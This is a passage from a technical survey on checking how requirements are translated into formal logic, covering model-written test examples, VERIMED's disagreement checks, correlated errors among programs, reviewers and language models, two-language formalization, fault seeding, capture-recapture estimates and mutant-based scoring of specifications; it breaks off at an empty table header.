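2. From the constraint's description in ordinary language, the model writes one example that should be allowed and one that should be forbidden.
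3. The model translates both examples into logic.
4. A solver checks that the formula allows the first and forbids the second.

In one puzzle, Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty formula requires only that there be *some* type they don't both repair. The model gives an example that the rule should forbid, in which both of them repair televisions. The faulty formula allows this example, so the check fails and the model tries to fix the formula.

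With GPT-4, the method answered 71.3% of 230 law-school admission questions correctly. It marked 21.7% of its answers as verified, and all of these were correct once the researchers had fixed errors in the dataset's answer key. On easier puzzles, it verified up to 75.2% of its answers. The perfect accuracy on verified law-school answers rests on only about 50 of them. An answer also counted as correct if the final multiple-choice selection was right, and a wrong formula can still lead to the right selection.

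The model's examples were often wrong as well. In a sample of cases that failed the check, only the example was wrong in 10%, and both the example and the formalization were wrong in another 23%. When both contain the same error, the check can pass. GPT-3.5, for instance, translated "Fiona is quiet" as its opposite in both the formula and the example. Dai and colleagues point out that different models also tend to make the same errors, so using a second model may not solve this.

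Examples written by a model leave out what the expert knows but the text doesn't state. The puzzles state everything needed to solve them, but the alarm sentence has no deadline. A model would probably write an allowed example where the alarm sounds during the overrun and a forbidden one where it never sounds. If the overrun comes in the first step, all five alarm formulas, F1 to F5, pass both tests. A model could also propose a late alarm as an example, but labeling it allowed or forbidden would be a guess about what the expert would accept.

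### Scenario review at Amazon

Amazon already sells a service that asks subject experts to judge scenarios. The service, called Automated Reasoning checks, turns a company's written policy into logical rules and uses them to check a chatbot's answers. According to AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, it generates scenarios that the rules allow and shows them to an expert, starting with those most likely to be wrong. The expert gives each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, the expert explains the problem in ordinary language, and the service proposes changes to the rules.

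In the documentation's example, a full-time employee with three months of service is eligible for parental leave, although the policy requires twelve. The reviewer rejects the scenario, which exposes a rule that is too weak. But because the rules allow every scenario shown, this review can't directly reveal a rule that is too strong. With F1, an expert would see only prompt alarms and approve them all. AWS also recommends testing the rules with questions and answers, which can catch a rule that rejects a correct answer.

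The documentation gives no figures for how accurately reviewers judge scenarios. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but this is for detecting correct chatbot responses. An and colleagues, who built the service, report a similar 99.4%, meaning that it wrongly approved an answer in only 10 of 1,689 decisions. They used rules that no human had reviewed, and the service recognized only 14.9% of the valid answers.

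The closest evidence on human review is a case study of an airline's refund policy. After people spent several person-hours revising the rules, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 in a test of 62 items, and the service recognized 20 of the 44 valid answers instead of 11. However, only about a third of the test items were new to the people revising the rules, and the study doesn't separate the effect of judging scenarios from the effect of other ways of reviewing the rules.

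## What does it show when separate formalizations agree or disagree?

Experts have limited time, so it helps to know which requirements most need their review. One way to find out is to have several people or models formalize the same requirement separately, then compare the formulas with a solver. Because each formula comes from the requirement itself, rather than from another formula as in a round trip, the comparison can expose a mistake that one formalizer made and another did not.

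If two formulas aren't equivalent, at most one of them matches what the expert meant. If they are equivalent, both may be right or both may contain the same mistake, and the solver's result doesn't show which.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Hall and Eiers use this idea in VERIMED, their tool for checking medical requirements. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, formalized each of their 64 dialysis requirements five times, at a setting that makes its answers vary. Every attempt had to use the same list of 85 variables. For each pair of formulas for the same requirement, the solver looked for a machine state that one allows and the other forbids. If it found one for any pair, the tool flagged the requirement as ambiguous.

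The tool flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%). Two of these set the limit for detecting air in the blood line at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min". Both ranges include 200, and the formulas disagreed about exactly that flow. A reviewer could easily overlook the overlap, but it is easy to see when the solver returns a flow of 200 as its example.

A flagged requirement isn't necessarily ambiguous, since a model can also formalize a clear sentence incorrectly, and Hall and Eiers did not separate the two causes. Some of their counts are also puzzling. They list 14 different formulas for one requirement, which is more than they could have obtained from five attempts. The list of flagged requirements is therefore more useful than the number of readings given for each.

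The absence of a flag proves even less. VERIMED's formulas describe a single instant, so no attempt could have produced F2 = G(p → (a ∨ X a)) or F3 = G(p → F a). Formalizers can't disagree about the alarm's missing deadline because the logic can't express deadlines. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they had to approximate requirements about time, such as the requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped".

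The tool's other checks found little in the same requirements. Besides the bypass requirement, the solver audits flagged only one as redundant. It applies if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit, but under another requirement the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The round trips raised no warnings. For a second device, a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, 135 of 144 formulas passed on the first try and the other nine passed after one repair. Some of those nine had lost an "else" branch or a constraint from a table.

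### Who chose the reading?

VERIMED shows the model the states on which its formulas differ and asks it to rewrite the requirement. Concrete cases are good feedback for a model. In a separate test, Hall and Eiers asked the model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and counted an answer as correct if the formulas implied it. The model got 55% right without feedback, 80% when the tool named the requirements that a wrong answer violated, and 98.5% when the tool also gave a counterexample.

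After the model rewrote the 12 flagged requirements, five new attempts to formalize each one gave equivalent formulas. But the model chose which reading to keep. It was instructed to change the text as little as possible until the formulas agreed, and any single reading can achieve that, whether or not the expert would choose it. The table gives four of the rewrites.

| Original requirement | After rewriting | What changed |
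|---|---|---|
| The pump delivers anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | It delivers exactly the set rate while the patient is connected and delivery is active | The option of a set volume has gone |
| After staff confirm that the filter is empty, the blood pump cannot be started | It cannot be started or kept running | A pump that is already running has to stop |
| The artery and vein connectors are connected to the patient simultaneously | Each is connected if and only if the other is | Leaving both disconnected is clearly allowed |
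| Two ranges for the air limit share the value 200 | A flow of 200 belongs to the lower range | The stricter air limit applies at 200 |

The last change looks sensible because it uses the more cautious limit. The first would probably lead to a misformalization, because it no longer covers a nurse who sets a volume instead of a rate. VERIMED passes the rewritten text to a user for review, but Hall and Eiers don't report whether an expert accepted these 12 versions. They acknowledge that their checks do not directly measure whether a formula is faithful to the original intent.

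If the model added "at some later time" to the alarm sentence, the formalizations would agree just as well, because every formalizer would then write F3. The solver's examples are more useful if an expert accepts or rejects them as scenarios before the model rewrites the sentence than if a model uses them to remove the disagreement.

### Why separate formalizers fail together

Agreement between two formalizations is weaker evidence that they are correct than it would be if the formalizers' errors were independent. Errors are almost never independent, even if the two formalizers never speak to each other. If they were, two formalizers who each get 12% of requirements wrong would both be wrong only 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of the time.

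Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why. They were writing about programs that fail on particular inputs, but the argument carries over to formalizers who misread particular requirements. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen formalizer misreads requirement x. Two formalizers who work separately both misread x with probability q(x)². Averaging over all requirements gives

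P(both wrong) = E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

Here E is the average over requirements and Var is the variance, which measures how much q differs from one requirement to another. The second step uses the definition of variance, Var(q) = E[q²] − E[q]². The term E[q]² is the value expected under independence. The excess over it is the variance in difficulty, so errors are independent only if every requirement is equally easy to misread.

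Suppose 20% of the requirements are hard, with q = 0.5, and the other 80% are easy, with q = 0.025. The average error rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 12%, as before. But the chance that both formalizers are wrong is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.000625 = 5.05%, nearly all of it from the hard requirements. That is about three and a half times the 1.44% expected if their errors were independent.

When both formulas for a requirement are wrong, the solver can still reveal a problem unless the formulas are equivalent. Let s be the chance that two such wrong formulas are equivalent. The table shows how often agreement is misleading in this example for several values of s.

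| s | Wrong formulas among all that agree | Wrong formulas among those that agree on a hard requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 3.6% | 38% |
| 1.00 | 5.9% | 50% |

Overall, agreement helps a lot, since a single formula is wrong 12% of the time. It helps much less on the hard requirements, and not at all if s is 1. The alarm could easily be such a case. If half the formalizers wrote F2 and half wrote F3, every wrong formula would be the same one, and two formalizers who agreed would be as likely to have written F3 as F2.

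Adding formalizers and taking a majority vote has the same problem. In the example, at least two of three formalizers are wrong on 10.1% of the requirements, only slightly below the 12% error rate for one. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 4.0%. When more than half of all formalizers would misread a requirement in the same way, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

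### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers relied on independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several people each write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority produce. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the idea.

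Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

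Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar questionnaire answers about which parts of the task they had found hardest, as one would expect if difficulty varies in the way Eckhardt and Lee describe.

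Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students sharply criticized the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual process and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the experiment their critics preferred had never tested independence. A NASA-led team had since tested independence on 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected it.

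Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had shown only that failures were not independent for one problem, not that separate versions are useless. In their experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of tests, while the average group of three using a majority vote failed on 0.004%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that later work by Hatton also found useful gains without independence.

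That benefit depends on mistakes being rare. The reply cites an earlier experiment by Kelly in which single programs failed on 27% of the test cases and groups of three still failed on 20%, although Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult cases. Formalizers also make mistakes often, as the LTL surveys showed, so Kelly's result may better predict how much a vote among them would reduce errors.

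These experiments tested programs, and they provide little evidence about how people interpret requirements. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes Knight and Leveson's result partly to shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications. But Knight and Leveson had improved their specification after problems in an earlier experiment, and they believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification. Formalizers work with requirements that still contain the kinds of ambiguity removed from that specification, so their errors could well overlap more than the programmers' errors did.

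### Laws that people encoded separately

Encoding legislation is closer to formalizing requirements, because the coders have to decide what a text means. In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants separately turned four exceptions to copyright infringement into rules in a formal logic. Their rules were 4% alike on average.

A week later, the three met for two hours to agree on names for the key legal terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the same act. This time their rules were 58% alike. With only three people and different sections each week, the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from the meeting. Part of the first week's gap was probably due to naming, since two people can write the same rule with different terms. But even in the second week, the coders interpreted the law differently, partly because of vague words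 and lists that might or might not be complete. Agreeing on terms could not settle these differences. It also has the same drawback as in a round trip, since everyone who uses a wrong term shares the error.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models make separate formalizations easy to produce. Two attempts by one model with the same prompt are separate in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, but both have the same probability q of getting a given requirement wrong. A different model might tend to get different requirements wrong, so using several models seems like an easy way to add variety.

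The evidence on how much this helps comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of answers, from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

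That last finding casts doubt on the idea that better models will make agreement more trustworthy. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain overlap more. One plausible reason is that better models stop making careless errors but still fail on questions that mislead almost everyone.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. However, identifying the best model in advance requires a set of questions with known answers.

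Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested directly whether it helps to pair models from different families. Their measure is how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the answer is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

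This expresses the same excess over independence as Eckhardt and Lee's variance. In the example with hard and easy requirements, ρ comes to 0.34.

Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% versus 8.4%). The models' accuracy mattered more than how different they were, so replacing a good second model with a weaker one for variety may be a mistake.

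They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which is to give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check doesn't detect the error. It would also miss the error of a model that reads the alarm sentence as F3, because the model can formalize the sentence's negation as ¬F3, and the two formulas will contradict each other as they should.

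None of these figures transfers directly to formulas. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and a claim can be wrong in only one way, but a requirement can be formalized wrongly in endless ways. Two wrong formulas should therefore match less often, and the measurements by Dai and colleagues below suggest that they do.

Amazon already uses repeated formalization. When correctness matters most, the system by An and colleagues translates a chatbot's answer into logic several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent. But it repeats this only for the chatbot's answer, so if the company's policy was formalized incorrectly, every translation is checked against the same wrong rules.

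### Formalizing in two languages

Dai and colleagues change the language the model writes in rather than the model itself. They start with the earlier exercise of finding the last drop in a list of numbers, which they had Qwen3.6-Flash formalize 30 times. Only five formulas were right, while eight made the same mistake of always permitting −1, the answer for a list with no drop. A vote for the most common meaning therefore selects a formula that is too weak.

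The right formula's main parts appeared in some of the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues reuse such parts as the vocabulary of two new languages, in four steps:

1. The model writes ten formulas for the task in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts each formula into pieces in two different ways. The pieces from one way of cutting become the building blocks of one language, and those from the other way become the building blocks of a second.
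3. The model formalizes the original task description ten times in each language.
4. A solver expands the building blocks back into ordinary logic. It accepts a formula only if an equivalent one exists in the other language.

The formula p → a could be built from the blocks "p → □" and "a" in one language, where □ is a gap for another block, and from "□ → □", "p" and "a" in the other. The first language needs two blocks and the second needs three, so the model can't turn one version into the other by renaming the blocks. Dai and colleagues call such a pair of languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. Both languages must be able to express each of the ten initial formulas, and no formula may have the same structure in both.

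Kelly and Avizienis tried something similar for programs in the 1980s, using specifications in three languages. Knight and Leveson objected that one person had written all three, so the specifications were independent only in syntax. The same objection applies here, because one model formalizes the task in both languages. Dai and colleagues assume that a different structure will make the model reason through the problem again.

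They tested the method on short Python exercises (HumanEval+) and harder competition problems (LiveCodeBench). They counted a formula as correct if it accepted every reference output and rejected every faulty program in the test set. The table averages results from three model settings under their strictest criterion, which also counts a formula as a failure if the solver times out on a reference output.

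| Method | HumanEval+: accepted formulas that are correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted formula | LiveCodeBench: accepted formulas that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Most common meaning | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Two languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

Without any check, 32% of the formulas for HumanEval+ and 19% of those for LiveCodeBench were correct. The two-language method did best in five of the six combinations of model setting and benchmark, and round trips did slightly better in the other.

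The two-language check has low coverage, but the initial attempts included a correct formula for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a formula for far more tasks than that, so it must often have accepted a wrong one. In verification, giving no answer is usually safer than giving a wrong one. Still, about two in five of the formulas that passed the two-language check failed the test for correctness, which is far too many for a medical pump.

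### How much the second language helps

Dai and colleagues also measured how often two wrong formulas for the same task were equivalent (s in the table of misleading agreement). For pairs of formulas in ordinary logic, the rates were 25.23% on HumanEval+ and 10.07% on LiveCodeBench. For pairs with one formula from each new language, the rates were 21.88% and 5.72%, respectively.

The fall on HumanEval+ is modest. In the example with hard and easy requirements, if s fell from 25% to 22%, the share of wrong formulas among those that agree on a hard requirement would fall from about 20% to 18%. The relative fall on LiveCodeBench is larger, at more than two fifths, but the method accepted formulas for few of those tasks.

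Voting accepts the largest group of equivalent formulas, however small, while the two-language method can decline to accept any. Some of the method's gain over voting may therefore come from declining doubtful tasks rather than from having fewer shared errors. A vote that required, say, two thirds of the formulas to agree would be a fairer comparison.

There is some evidence that the choice of languages matters. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a random half of the initial formulas and dropped the rules about structure, the share of accepted formulas that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms. However, after this change a language might also be unable to express some of the initial formulas, so the test does not isolate the effect of different structures.

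The method failed in 216 cases. In 39% of these it accepted a wrong formula, usually because none of the initial formulas was correct. The building blocks all come from those formulas. If ten attempts at the alarm requirement all produced F3, neither language would contain a block for "next", so the model could not build F2. Most of the other failures occurred because the model wrote no usable formula in one of the languages, or because the solver could not match any pair.

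The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens (the small units of text that language models process) as voting and 2.5 times as many as round trips.

Disagreement between the two new languages was also useful. One exercise asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what should happen if the second word is empty. Among 22 usable formulas in ordinary logic, the largest group, 13 formulas, required the answer "true", and only two required "false", so an engineer looking at that vote would have seen a clear majority for "true". But in one of the new languages, eight of ten formulas required "false", while all ten in the other required "true".

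The results in each language alone suggested near-certainty, and only comparing them revealed a question that the user has to answer. The researchers came across this single case by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method exposes ambiguity. But it does show that a model can give the same reading of an ambiguous sentence almost every time, which is why VERIMED's five attempts in one logic may miss some ambiguities.

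### One misleading sentence

All these formalizers start from the same text. Using different people, models and languages can reduce errors in translating the text into formulas, but it can't correct errors in the text itself. If the author typed 400 mL and meant 40 mL, every careful formalizer will write 400, and the solver will report that the formalizations agree.

A requirement that is clear but mistaken has a q close to 1 in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The most accurate readers are the most likely to get it wrong, because they formalize exactly what is written. Unlike an ambiguous sentence, it gives formalizers no chance to disagree.

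If some formalizers of the alarm requirement read "the alarm shall activate" as "at once" and others as "eventually", the solver will find a run with a late alarm, and someone can ask the expert about the deadline. But if they all read it as "at once", they will all write F1 = G(p → a), which forbids the one-step delay that the expert would accept. Their agreement is good evidence of how people read the sentence, but it is no evidence that its author considered the delay.

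To catch such errors, people have to start working separately before the text is written. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which two specifications were written independently in a formal language and compared mathematically, so that the team could repair the faults before anyone wrote a program. Two pump experts could likewise write down, without seeing each other's version, when the alarm must sound. If only one of them included a deadline, its absence from the other version would be easy to notice.

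Even then, the two need a common account of what the pump is for, as Knight and Leveson point out, and that account can be wrong too. Experts with the same training may also leave out the same things.

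## How are checking methods tested with planted errors?

When a reviewer overlooks a wrong formula, usually nobody finds out, so ordinary use doesn't reveal how often a checking method fails. Researchers can measure this with fault seeding. They plant known errors in requirements or formulas they trust, then have people or tools search for the errors without seeing a list of them. The detection rate is the share of planted errors found.

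Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in the formulas for an infusion pump. One error replaces the intended alarm formula, F2 = G(p → (a ∨ X a)), with F3 = G(p → F a), which has no deadline. If a reviewer finds 15 of the 20 errors, the detection rate is 75%. With so few errors, chance can change this rate a lot, so careful researchers also report a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The 95% interval for this reviewer is 53% to 89%. Even a reviewer who found all 20 might have a true rate as low as 84%.

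The test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every formula catches every planted error. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formulas are wrong, and a method flags 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It flags 45 wrong formulas and 190 right ones, so only 19% of the formulas it flags are wrong.

Reviewers usually find genuine errors as well as planted ones, and the share of planted errors they find helps to estimate how many genuine ones remain. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an experiment by Knight and Myers in which 14 graduate students inspected a C program with 45 planted defects and found 30 of them. The students also raised 115 other issues, about 26 of which seemed to affect how the program ran. If genuine defects were as easy to find as planted ones, those 26 would be two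 thirds of the genuine defects, and about 13 more would remain. Later experiments make that assumption doubtful.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates the number of undiscovered errors without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) applies it to two reviewers who work separately.

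| | Reviewer B found it | Reviewer B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A found it | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewer A missed it | 4 | unknown |

Reviewer A found 12 errors, and reviewer B found half of them (6). If B also found half of all the errors, then B's 10 errors are half of a total of 20. The reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so about 4 remain. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total is N = n₁n₂/m.

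This formula fails if the reviewers find no errors in common, and it can be biased when the numbers are small. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 for the example. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six estimators in simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. Chapman's was the best for deciding whether a document needed a second inspection.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. That assumption is false when some errors are much easier to find than others, since both reviewers then tend to find the easy ones. Suppose a document has 10 easy errors, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and 8.3 of them are the same. The estimated total is then 11 × 11/8.3, or about 14.6. The reviewers have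 found 13.7 different errors on average, so the estimate implies that about one remains, when there are about 16.

This is the same excess overlap that Eckhardt and Lee derived for programs that fail together. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that an estimate can be somewhat off and still lead to the right decision. If reviewers find 20 of 30 defects and the organization wants them to find at least 57%, estimating 24 defects instead of 30 doesn't change the decision. But in the example with easy and hard errors, the reviewers seem to have found 94% when they have found 46%, and the organization would wrongly stop looking. An error that every reviewer will miss, such as a deadline none of them has thought of, doesn't affect the estimate.

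### Teams inspecting requirements

In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave nine teams the same requirements document with a known number of planted faults. According to the review by Porter and colleagues, there were 99 faults and each team had three graduate students. The average team found 35% of the faults, and all nine together found 78%. No fault appeared on every team's list.

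If all the faults had been equally hard to find and the teams had been independent, the chance that all nine would miss a given fault would have been 0.65⁹, or about 2%. But 22% of the faults were missed by all nine teams, so some faults must have been much harder to find than others.

On average, each fault found appeared on about four teams' lists (9 × 35% ÷ 78%), which implies that the teams duplicated more of each other's work than Schneider and colleagues suggested. Extra teams did help, but the inspection took 324 person-hours, about four for each fault found.

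Better instructions may be cheaper than more teams. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested this with 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies. Each team inspected specifications for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Most of each specification was in a formal notation made up of tables, so the task was fairly close to reviewing formulas. The teams used three ways of reading:

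- **Ad hoc:** Reviewers had a list of fault types but no advice on how to find them.
- **Checklist:** All reviewers worked through the same detailed questions.
- **Scenario-based:** Each reviewer followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. A "scenario" here is a set of reading instructions, not a case for an expert to accept or reject.

The table shows the average share of known faults that a team found.

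| Way of reading | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenario-based | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenario-based reading did best in every column. Overall, it raised the detection rate from 35% to 51% for students and from 21% to 38% for professionals. Its procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, but students who used them did no worse on other faults. Reviewers of a set of temporal formulas could therefore split the work, with one checking only deadlines, another checking boundary values, and a third checking what each symbol measures.

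The professionals did worse than the students, but each of their averages comes from only two teams, so this is weak evidence about whether experience helps.

Team meetings didn't help. Among the professionals, teams found new faults in meetings amounting to 5.0% of the known total, but left out 6.7% that one of their members had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reviewer out of a correct objection, or that the reviewer may forget it. An engineer who collects objections to formulas should probably record them before reviewers discuss them.

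Both experiments used naturally occurring faults rather than planted ones. The researchers had inspected the documents themselves and found 42 faults in one and 26 in the other. Such faults are more realistic, but the detection rates depend on how complete the researchers' list was. A fault that both the researchers and the reviewers missed did not lower anyone's score. The reviewers' forms had a place to mark false positives, but the experiments' four main measures don't include a false-alarm rate.

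### What people notice while formalizing

Writing a formula is also a kind of check, since the formalizer has to decide exactly what the sentence means. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues measured how many defects people notice while formalizing requirements. Small teams of students at two German universities turned 42 requirements for the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet, into models that a computer could usually simulate. Each team used a different modelling language and spent at least 100 hours on the task.

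The researchers knew of 57 defects in the requirements: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts. They had concluded from earlier studies that planting defects in a finished document was impractical. Invented defects are less varied than real ones, and a requirements document often repeats information, so a planted error can contradict a hint elsewhere in the text. They therefore used the defects that arise naturally in a first draft, which they identified through a thorough review and the students' questions.

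Teams at Kaiserslautern could report problems to the document's author, who acted as the customer. The table shows what happened to the two most common kinds of defect there.

| Outcome | Ambiguities | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| The team reported it | 14% | 39% |
| The team resolved it correctly without reporting it | 57% | 16% |
| The team turned it into a different error | 20% | 4% |
| The team copied it into the model | 9% | 21% |

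The pattern is clear even though the rows average slightly different sets of teams and some omissions concerned matters that the models didn't cover. An omission often leaves a visible gap in a model, but an ambiguity tends to disappear as soon as someone formalizes it. Interviews showed that the teams often hadn't recognized ambiguities at all. Someone could likewise formalize the alarm sentence as F3 without noticing its other readings.

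Most of the unreported guesses were right, perhaps because people can easily imagine how a toy should behave. Kamsties and colleagues warn that guesses are more likely to be wrong for a complex system. Also, all the omissions could be detected without knowing the application, so the 39% may not apply to an unstated medical assumption.

At Munich, a tighter timetable left the teams no time to write reports and wait for answers. They misread 37% of the ambiguities, compared with 20% where teams had time to ask. Being able to ask the customer probably helped, but the sites used different languages and had only three or four teams each.

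### Scoring specifications with faulty programs

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers who study formalization by language models often automate the whole test. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, judge a postcondition, a condition that a function's result must satisfy, in two steps:

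1. They run a trusted program on a set of test inputs. The condition counts as correct if it accepts every output. A condition that is too strong usually fails this step.
2. They run a set of faulty programs, or mutants, on the same inputs. The completeness score is the share of mutants for which the condition rejects at least one output. A condition that is too weak scores low.

If C is the set of mutants, T the set of test inputs and c(i) the output of mutant c on input i, then

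completeness = |{c ∈ C : the condition rejects (i, c(i)) for some i ∈ T}| / |C|

A condition that accepts everything passes the first step but scores 0 on the second. Dai and colleagues scored their contrapuntal languages with an all-or-nothing version of this test.

The score depends on where the mutants come from. Endres and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each of 164 Python exercises and kept the wrong ones as "natural" bugs. To get more bugs, they asked for another 200 solutions per exercise and told the model to include an error. Conditions caught a smaller share of the natural bugs than of the full set in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, so the deliberate errors were easier to catch than those the model made while trying to be right. With GPT-4 and a prompt for full conditions, they caught 81% of the natural bugs and 85% of the full set. With a prompt for simpler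 conditions, they caught 40% and 52%.

Real bugs seem even harder to catch. The conditions caught 64 of 525 historical bugs from Java projects, or about 12%. The Java programs were much larger and more complicated than the exercises, so the kind of bug doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, we shouldn't expect a score of 85% on mutants to carry over to everyday work.

Different ways of making mutants also expose different weaknesses. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) combines mutants made by fixed rules with mutants written by a language model. Leaving out the model-written ones raised Claude 4.5's score from 21% to 29%, and leaving out the rule-made ones raised LLaMA 4's from 9% to 13%. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), a program first makes simple changes, such as swapping plus and minus, and a language model adds subtler ones only if necessary. *SpecRL*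 (2026) uses a language model to propose wrong outputs directly, without making faulty programs. These outputs target boundary values and other cases that a weak specification might allow.

Some specifications, such as Dafny contracts that make statements about every possible integer, can't run as code. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri therefore uses Dafny's verifier to check, for each test, whether a specification accepts the right output and rejects up to five altered ones.

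One example is a function that returns the elements two lists share. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right output is 4, 5. The specification requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear twice. It rejects the altered output 6, but accepts 4 alone or 5 alone, because it doesn't require the result to include *all* the shared elements. The specification scored 0.6, although people had labelled it "strong".

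Lahiri applied the test to 64 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the human labels. At least two other specifications labelled strong turned out to be too weak. In three further cases, the specification was fine but the people who prepared the tests had copied a value incorrectly. For example, one test gave the cube of 5 as 25. Someone therefore has to look at the disagreements to find out whether the error is in the specification or in the labels or tests used to judge it.

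A verifier can also reject an output for the wrong reason. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses a function that swaps upper and lower case. A specification that allowed every result should have scored 0 on the mutants, but it scored 0.09 because the verifier couldn't complete an unrelated proof about one of them. A specification written by a language model scored 0.36. It allowed too few inputs and too many results, but the score alone didn't reveal either problem.

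These tests usually treat one output as right and any other as wrong, which is their biggest drawback for requirements like the alarm. Suppose the trusted pump sounds its alarm in the same step as the overrun, and a mutant sounds it one step later. F1 = G(p → a) gains a point for rejecting the mutant, while F2 loses one for accepting it, even though the expert would want it accepted. The test would favour F1, which is too strong. Anyone using mutants to test requirements that leave a choice open must first ask the expert whether each mutant is wrong.

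### What VERIMED's test measured

Hall and Eiers report one of the highest detection rates for planted errors in requirements. They made 256 mutants from the 64 dialysis requirements they had formalized with VERIMED, using four types of fault from reports of dialysis machine problems collected by the US Food and Drug Administration. A solver compared each mutant with the original formula.

| Type of fault | Detected |
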